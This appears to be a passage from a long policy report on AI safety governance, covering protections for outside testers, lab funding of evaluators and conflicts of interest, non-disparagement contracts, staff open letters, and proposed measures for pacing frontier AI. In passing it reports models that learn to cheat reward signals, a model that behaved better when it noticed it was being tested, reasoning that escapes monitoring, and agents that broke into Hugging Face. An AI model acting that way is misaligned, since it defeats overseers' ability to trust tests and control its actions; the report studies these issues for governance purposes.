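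**Protection for good-faith testers** is cheaper and could begin immediately. Someone who tests a public chatbot's safeguards has to send it the kind of request a criminal would, and the company may close their account. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still ban or sue researchers. A law, or a binding promise from the labs, could protect testers who report flaws privately first and don't harm anyone.

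Testers also need to know that they are testing the real product. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that let its products silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. A safety researcher who triggered such a rule by accident would have published results about a model that no ordinary customer used. Protection should therefore include a promise not to change a model's behaviour for testers without telling them. These protections would not help anyone study a model before its release.

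**Public computing resources** would let outsiders do useful work without a lab's permission. In the bargaining example, that is worth a point to the evaluator. Konwinski proposes a research commons that would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them state-of-the-art models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He argues that safety depends on people being able to find and correct one another's mistakes, and that the best researchers shouldn't have to join a secretive company to do it.

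A commons would struggle to match the labs' scale. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the larger public machines for AI research, has about 5,400 advanced chips, while a leading lab can use hundreds of thousands. One percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing would be about $400 million a year. Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the labs' budgets and hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to ideas the labs overlook. That is plausible for research on how models work, which often needs only a moderately capable model, but less so for finding out whether the newest model is dangerous. A commons with frontier models would also be another target for thieves.

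These remedies are for outsiders. For safety teams inside the labs, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Unless someone checks that labs provide this share, it could go undelivered, as the computing power promised to Superalignment did. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every job their chips run and publish audited totals. They think good auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of a lab's total computing power, audits could detect a large cut in capabilities research but could not confirm a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

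The supply of evaluators may limit all of this. David Rein took part in the reviews at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR had only 31 people and Apollo 19 in the 2025 count. If a law required several months of outside testing for each frontier model next year, there might be too few competent evaluators, and labs would have to wait or settle for weaker ones. A right of access would therefore need to come with money to train more evaluators, preferably from someone other than the labs.

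## Does money or employment from the labs silence criticism?

Money and jobs from the labs probably silence some criticism, but nobody has measured how much. In the clearest case, OpenAI used contracts until 2024 to stop former staff from criticising it. The influence of donations is harder to detect, and some safety groups with financial ties to a lab have criticised that lab severely.

### How much money is coming?

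Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and the value of the pledge tripled in 2026. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued it at $37.8 billion, based on a $380 billion company valuation and an estimate of what each founder owned. By October, Anthropic had published the actual shareholdings, and *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price to estimate the pledge at about $79 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued it at $112 billion, based on the November sale price of $83 a share. At the closing price on 23 November, it was worth about $118 billion.

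No charity can count on this money yet. Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided who will receive the money, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. They also wouldn't lose control of the company by giving shares away. Sataua notes that a founder could donate 98% of their stake and still help decide how the group casts its 50.1% of the shareholder votes.

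Employees may give sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff are in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company gives longer-serving employees' charities three shares for each one they pledge, so a pledge of $1 million can bring charities $4 million. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a charitable fund that it owns.

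Much of this money may go to other causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that charities in global health and animal welfare were already hoping for a share. But safety research is such a small field that even a little of the money would greatly increase its funding. One percent of the founders' pledge would be about $1.2 billion. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, which is 30–40% of all tracked funding.

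Coefficient Giving has financial and family ties to Anthropic. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the company. According to AsiaOne, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit. Holden Karnofsky, one of Coefficient Giving's founders, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant.

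Depending on a few donors can hurt a group even if the donors ask for nothing in return. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and had to live off its savings. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because a charity can record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Still, a group in that position would think hard before upsetting a donor.

### Whose money do safety groups accept?

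Policies on conflicts of interest range from a near-total ban on lab money to nothing at all.

| Group | Policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier labs | Labs give it free use of their models |
| Transluce | May take money from labs and their employees, but publishes the share | Someone who has just left a lab no longer counts as an employee |
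| Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI | Takes money from labs | Readers have to judge the work that a lab paid for |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Had no published policy on gifts from lab employees in March 2026 | Outsiders can't tell what these groups would refuse |

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. METR now says on its website that it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". But its donors include pooled funds run by Longview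 Philanthropy, which Transformer expects to attract gifts from Anthropic's staff. The rule may not cover those gifts, because if the funds' managers choose where the money goes, the employees haven't directed it to METR.

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a lab from evaluating that lab's models. It is now assessing OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so the donations could bias its assessment toward harshness as well as leniency.

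Epoch AI's experience shows why funding has to be disclosed early. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. The score may have been legitimate, but people had good reason to doubt it. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

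The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups, has written a common standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's employment question covers only work for the lab or a direct competitor during the evaluation. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the share sale was discussing a job there, yet the correct answer was "No". Bak-Coleman learned of this from METR's own disclosures. Another METR evaluator had recently left OpenAI before working on a report that covered it. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous four years. A similar rule that also covered job talks would have applied to both cases.

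The standard is also weak on assessors' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. The American Heart Association is stricter. It lets people with ties to a competing drug company discuss its medical guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations.

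Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on one client's fee, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies because it sells consulting to them.

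### How could money change what people say?

A donor can influence a field without ever threatening anyone. Three mechanisms are plausible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | A group drops a criticism because it fears losing a donor | Drafts that became milder during funding talks, or groups that speak up once a grant ends |
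| Selection by funders | Donors support groups whose sincere views suit the labs | Critical groups growing more slowly than friendly groups that do equally good work |
| Shared social circles | An evaluator trusts a lab's explanation because it comes from a friend | Outsiders who see the same evidence reaching harsher conclusions |

Donors' choices about which groups to fund can change a field even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose groups that want binding limits on the labs and groups that help labs improve voluntarily each have $10 million a year. If donors increase the critics' budgets by 10% a year and the helpers' by 50%, the critics' share of the money will fall from half to about 17% in five years, even if nobody changes their mind or withholds a finding.

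Conflict-of-interest policies deal mostly with self-censorship. They can stop an evaluator from taking a lab's money, but they can't stop donors from preferring evaluators who already agree with the lab.

### Do safety groups hold back?

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that some safety groups privately backed *The MisAnthropic Statement* but feared for their relationships or funding. If he is right, those groups censored themselves. But his organisation led the campaign, so he had a reason to interpret silence as agreement. He also has ties to xAI, an Anthropic competitor that named him its safety adviser in 2023, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*.

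No group seems to have publicly confirmed or denied his account. We would expect this silence whether or not the account is true, because a group that confirmed it would run the risk it feared. An inexpensive, anonymous survey of groups that did not sign could settle the matter. It would also need to ask whether they disagreed with the Statement, since a group might share the concerns in it and still think it unfair to single out one company.

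Labs can also pressure critics without using donations. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI policy. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* cites an NBC News report that six other non-profits received them. Encode had supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in a court filing, and other recipients had opposed the company's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask those questions, but a small non-profit can barely afford the lawyers it needs to answer a broad subpoena, and this may discourage other critics.

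The evidence against widespread silence is also substantial. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute both signed the Statement. The Center for AI Safety received nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), but it still organised a campaign against a company in which Coefficient's main backer had invested. Some of these critics may have risked little funding, because Anthropic's donors were unlikely to support groups like Soares's anyway.

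SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, is a better test because it had more to lose. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's rating three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first, which could reflect favouritism or worse practices at other companies.

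Lab employees have spoken up too. Evan Hubinger and several colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning two months before the company's shares went on sale. METR and Redwood publicly reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and Apollo criticised the terms of its access while it still needed that access. These cases rule out a general ban on criticism, but a group could still publish one damaging result and leave out another.

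### Do funders choose agreeable groups?

Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, expects Anthropic's money to go disproportionately to groups that test models, study alignment or design practical rules for companies. It doubts that PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will receive much. Holly Elmore of PauseAI has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason.

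Karnofsky has given the prediction some support. He wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company. In the same post he argued for helping companies take safety measures "that don't slow them down". Donors who agree with him have a sincere reason to prefer groups that don't ask for a slowdown.

Elmore's charge is hard to prove because a donor may think that protests don't work. A fair test would compare applications of similar quality from groups that disagree about binding limits. Outsiders don't have those applications, but they can watch how budgets change once Anthropic's employees start to give. If groups that call for binding limits grow as quickly as the rest, the selection theory will look weak. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the danger of concentration and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

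Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers for a 2022 study. The share with authors from companies rose from 24% to 55% in a decade, and almost none of the papers discussed possible harms. This is consistent with industry ties discouraging criticism, but it doesn't show that companies caused the lack of attention to harm.

A 2025 study by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared safety papers from five companies with those from six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. The labs may be avoiding subjects that could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. They may also be doing the work they have the best equipment for and leaving the rest to universities. To separate these explanations,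 someone would have to track whether researchers change subjects when they move between universities and labs.

### Do evaluators and lab staff know each other too well?

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares an office with lab employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises METR's candour but concludes that METR isn't independent. In accounting, someone who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally be considered too conflicted to audit it.

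One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, quotes METR's reply that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. That timing removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the investigator still has personal ties to the field. Companies and safety officials defend such ties by saying that AI research has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a lab are well placed to test its models.

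They are right about expertise, since an evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know where a lab could hide a problem. But under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman applies this test by asking how people would react if BP and Shell's investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies; many people would probably want a second opinion.

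A second opinion would also be the best way to measure the effect of friendship. A lab could give the same evidence to METR and to a team of bank examiners or computer security specialists with no friends in the industry. If the second team reached much harsher conclusions, either friendship or METR's better understanding of AI could explain the difference, so both teams would have to publish their reasoning. Nobody seems to have tried this with a frontier lab.

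### What does drug research suggest?

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship much more carefully in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51) and 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the independent studies of a drug reached favourable conclusions, we would expect about two-thirds of the sponsored ones to do so.

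The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). The influence must therefore have come partly from choices these checks miss. For example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or not publish a disappointing trial. A lab could similarly influence an evaluation by choosing which model the evaluator tests and which results stay confidential.

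We can't simply apply the 1.34 to AI safety. A drug company often designs the trial it pays for and controls the data, while METR takes no lab money and writes its own conclusions. The closest match in AI is a lab's own safety testing, followed by an evaluation the lab pays for and, more distantly, a lab employee's donation to a charity. But drug companies must register many trials in advance and show regulators detailed results. AI evaluations have fewer such safeguards, so a similar tie could do more damage.

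The drug figures show that sponsorship can noticeably affect research without making it worthless, since many sponsored trials still report unfavorable results. So a few critical reports from evaluators with ties to the labs don't prove that the ties have no effect.

### Contracts that forbade criticism

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign, even though he thought his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

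Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take people's shares, though Vox found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI said it had never used this power. It dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and let Kokotajlo keep his shares. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them.

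These contracts are much stronger evidence than anything about donations because their wording shows an intent to silence criticism. They may also explain why the public had heard so little from former staff. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed that silence could have thought former staff were satisfied.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. William Saunders was one of them, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to do four things:

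- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not punish people who go public after other methods have failed.

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report something illegal. The signers argued that this was not enough, because many of the risks that worried them came from activities that were not yet illegal.

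California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. It forbids a frontier developer to punish certain employees for reporting a reasonable belief that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it protects only reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. Coxon worked on pretraining and posted his warning on X, so the law probably would not have protected him on either count.

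European law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger, but the person must generally be reporting a breach of the law. In the United States, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide and stop companies from making them sign these rights away.

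Whistleblower laws can't remove the pressure that comes from owning shares. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a warning made the price fall by 10%. An employee who planned to give the money away would feel similar pressure because charities would receive less, especially with the company's match.

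### Do safety groups have too much influence?

Some critics think instead that safety groups influence the labs. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that opposes online censorship, compares safety evaluators to the disinformation experts who advised social media companies. The group says the evaluators are using government ties, industry allies and media pressure to make themselves overseers of AI. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI.

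The commentator Kevin Bass (2026) goes furthest, claiming that METR depends financially on more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures Foundation, part of Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy. He argues that this money funds both warnings about AI and the evaluators who offer to deal with the danger.

METR's published list of donors does not support Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The list does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, and it includes funders from outside the movement, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. However, METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2022, and METR's current donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn supports. These links justify disclosure, but they are much weaker than being on Anthropic's payroll.

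Bass also exaggerates how much a safety group would care about the share price. Suppose a group expects to receive $10 million in Anthropic shares. A critical report that lowers the price by 10% would cost the group $1 million, but offending the donor could cost it the full $10 million. The group therefore has much more reason to worry about offending its donor, and a policy like METR's addresses that worry directly.

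Still, safety groups have real influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously, which helped safety advocates get jobs at labs, think tanks and the federal government. METR says it prototyped the approach behind many companies' scaling policies, and it now advises the European AI Office. The groups in the AI Evaluator Forum are writing standards for work that a future law might require labs to buy, which gives them a financial interest in such a law even if they take no money from labs now.

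In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander answers the related claim that companies invented the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher. He adds that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a good answer to the claim that the warnings are insincere, but it doesn't address whether donors have too much influence over which warnings the public hears and which remedies governments consider.

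Safety groups' influence is also limited. They could not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, and they still need the labs' permission to study unreleased models. Some White House officials consider them too close to the companies, according to Curi. An evaluator can therefore strongly influence a standard's wording but have very little influence over whether a lab trains its next model.

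People who fear capture by the labs and people who fear capture by safety groups could both support a compulsory levy on every frontier lab, which a public body would use to hire evaluators. This would stop labs from cutting off critics and private donors from deciding which evaluators survive, but the government could then cut off critics instead. Foundation for Freedom Online already objects to METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The public body would need fixed funding for several years and a board that neither the labs nor the administration could dismiss.

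## Can researchers at rival labs slow development together?

Researchers at rival labs can push their employers toward a joint slowdown, as they did in 2026, but they can't carry one out by themselves. A workable agreement would need a measure of progress that labs can't easily fake, inspectors who see unreleased models, and a government that can punish cheating. To last long, it would also have to include China.

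### Why do labs listen to their researchers?

Very few people know how to improve on the best models, and every lab wants to hire them. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people worldwide could build a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown by the time the piece was written, but star researchers were still earning $5 million a year or more.

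Staff have used this leverage before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The OpenAI revolt is weak evidence that staff could slow a lab down, because it protected the company's growth and a planned sale of employees' shares.

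People who turn down a job at an AI company can also influence that company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters.

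Three things limit what staff can do. First, many own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind. Second, executives control the budget for training runs and can usually replace someone who resigns. If that person joins a rival, frontier development may not slow at all. Third, models are doing more of the work. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. People still direct that work, but a walkout will disrupt a lab less as its models need less direction, so researchers who want to use their leverage may have to do it soon.

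### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their employers to resist the pressure. The signers wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. In the two-lab game, the letter corresponds to raising each lab's confidence that its rival will be careful.

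OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that it kept limits on both uses. Staff pressure may have helped secure those limits, or OpenAI may have wanted them anyway, but the letter did not stop OpenAI from taking business that its competitor had lost by refusing. A lab that slowed down alone would also risk losing business to its competitors.

### What did the July statement ask for?

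*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It warns that AI research may soon be automated and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks only that the US government back international work on the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

The statement does not call for any lab to slow down now, specify when a slowdown should begin or commit its signers to anything. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it was deliberately narrow so that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares thought the wording was too soft. A reader might take "emerging risks" to mean more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while a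 signer might mean human extinction.

The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. The capabilities researchers who signed included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. The safety researchers included Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

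In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was absent. These shares are far too small for a strike, though the signers were much more senior than average.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios, so it was not purely a staff rebellion. The companies gave up little by endorsing it, since it required nothing of them. Meta is a better example of staff acting independently. Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that doom-laden talk and centralised control were more dangerous, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a report from a Chinese business site. His chief scientist, Zhao, had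 signed the statement.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. This may be its main achievement, since after July a lab's leaders could no longer assume that only their own staff were worried.

### What did Amodei propose?

On 12 September Amodei, who had signed the statement, called for the industry to slow down. He thought slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models they had then about how dangerous ones would behave. By 2026 they could learn a lot, and Amodei believed that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each lab, common standards and speed limits among companies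 in democracies, and an attempt at an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Three of Dario Amodei's rivals backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the talk of slowing down was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suited the companies (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

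Amodei's November essay turned the idea into an outline for a law.

| Part of the proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Outside testing | Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly employee-like access would check each company's safety practices |
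| Power to block | The government could stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk |
| Waiting period | For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger model to improve future ones |

He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would keep existing negligence-based liability rules. But he rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

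The waiting period is the newest idea in the list, and it would delay development by less than its full length. Suppose a lab's newest model lets researchers work twice as fast as the previous one did, and building the next model would take 120 days with the newest model's help. If the researchers have to wait 60 days before using the newest model, they can still do 30 days' worth of the work with the older one. They do the other 90 days' worth at full speed, so the next model arrives after 150 days, 30 days later than it otherwise would. The more a new model speeds up research, the longer the delay, so the rule slows development most when self-improvement is fastest.

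Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the idea but wants a longer wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the group's model, which assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Length of wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
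|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continued, though the group thinks its estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, since a delay can reduce a company's sales without slowing its research much.

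*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, but other labs were asking for something similar. On the day the essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, and for labs to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) pointed out that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without a new law.

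### What would an agreement measure?

Labs can't agree to limit the speed of development until they agree on how to measure it. The easiest measure is the computing power used to train a model, and laws in California and New York already apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But on 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that. This is a strong reason to doubt the measure.

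In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years, and a fixed limit on operations per training run would no longer stop anyone from building it. Kaplan thinks a lab could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. Labs would still need huge amounts of computing power for experiments, which a limit on single runs would not cover.

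In November Pachocki suggested measuring *pretraining loss* instead. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the right piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51. Labs would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though this helped competitors see where the company stood.

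Unlike many benchmarks, loss doesn't reach a maximum score, and a lab can measure it early, before the reinforcement learning that turns a model into an agent. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet Synced describes these problems in detail (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)).

First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, as OpenAI's older models clearly show. The capability score below comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

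| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

The second problem is that a lab could easily make its loss look worse. For example, it could change the last stage of pretraining in a way that raises the loss but leaves the product just as good for customers, who don't pay for low loss. By contrast, to score worse on a capability index, a lab would have to make its product worse or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that labs could game the measure. They still think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other ways of pacing.

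Third, a limit on pretraining could push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and if one rewards the wrong thing, a model may learn to cheat to score higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Kaplan's post, that labs could also use the time to find better training methods. They might then make a large jump in capabilities when the limit ended.

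Kaplan's evidence that a loss limit could fail is strong, but his evidence that it could make models more dangerous is weaker. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. But the strongest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Kaplan also acknowledges that better-pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

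Kaplan would therefore combine loss with a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining measures makes cheating harder but leaves more to argue about. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

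Another option is to limit the total computing power that a lab spends on capabilities research, including experiments. This avoids the problem with single training runs, but someone has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let a lab relabel dangerous work as safety. Under such a rule, much of the work on RLHF would probably count as capabilities research, whatever the researchers intended. The limit would restrict some useful safety work, but it would be much harder to evade.

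### What would make labs slow down?

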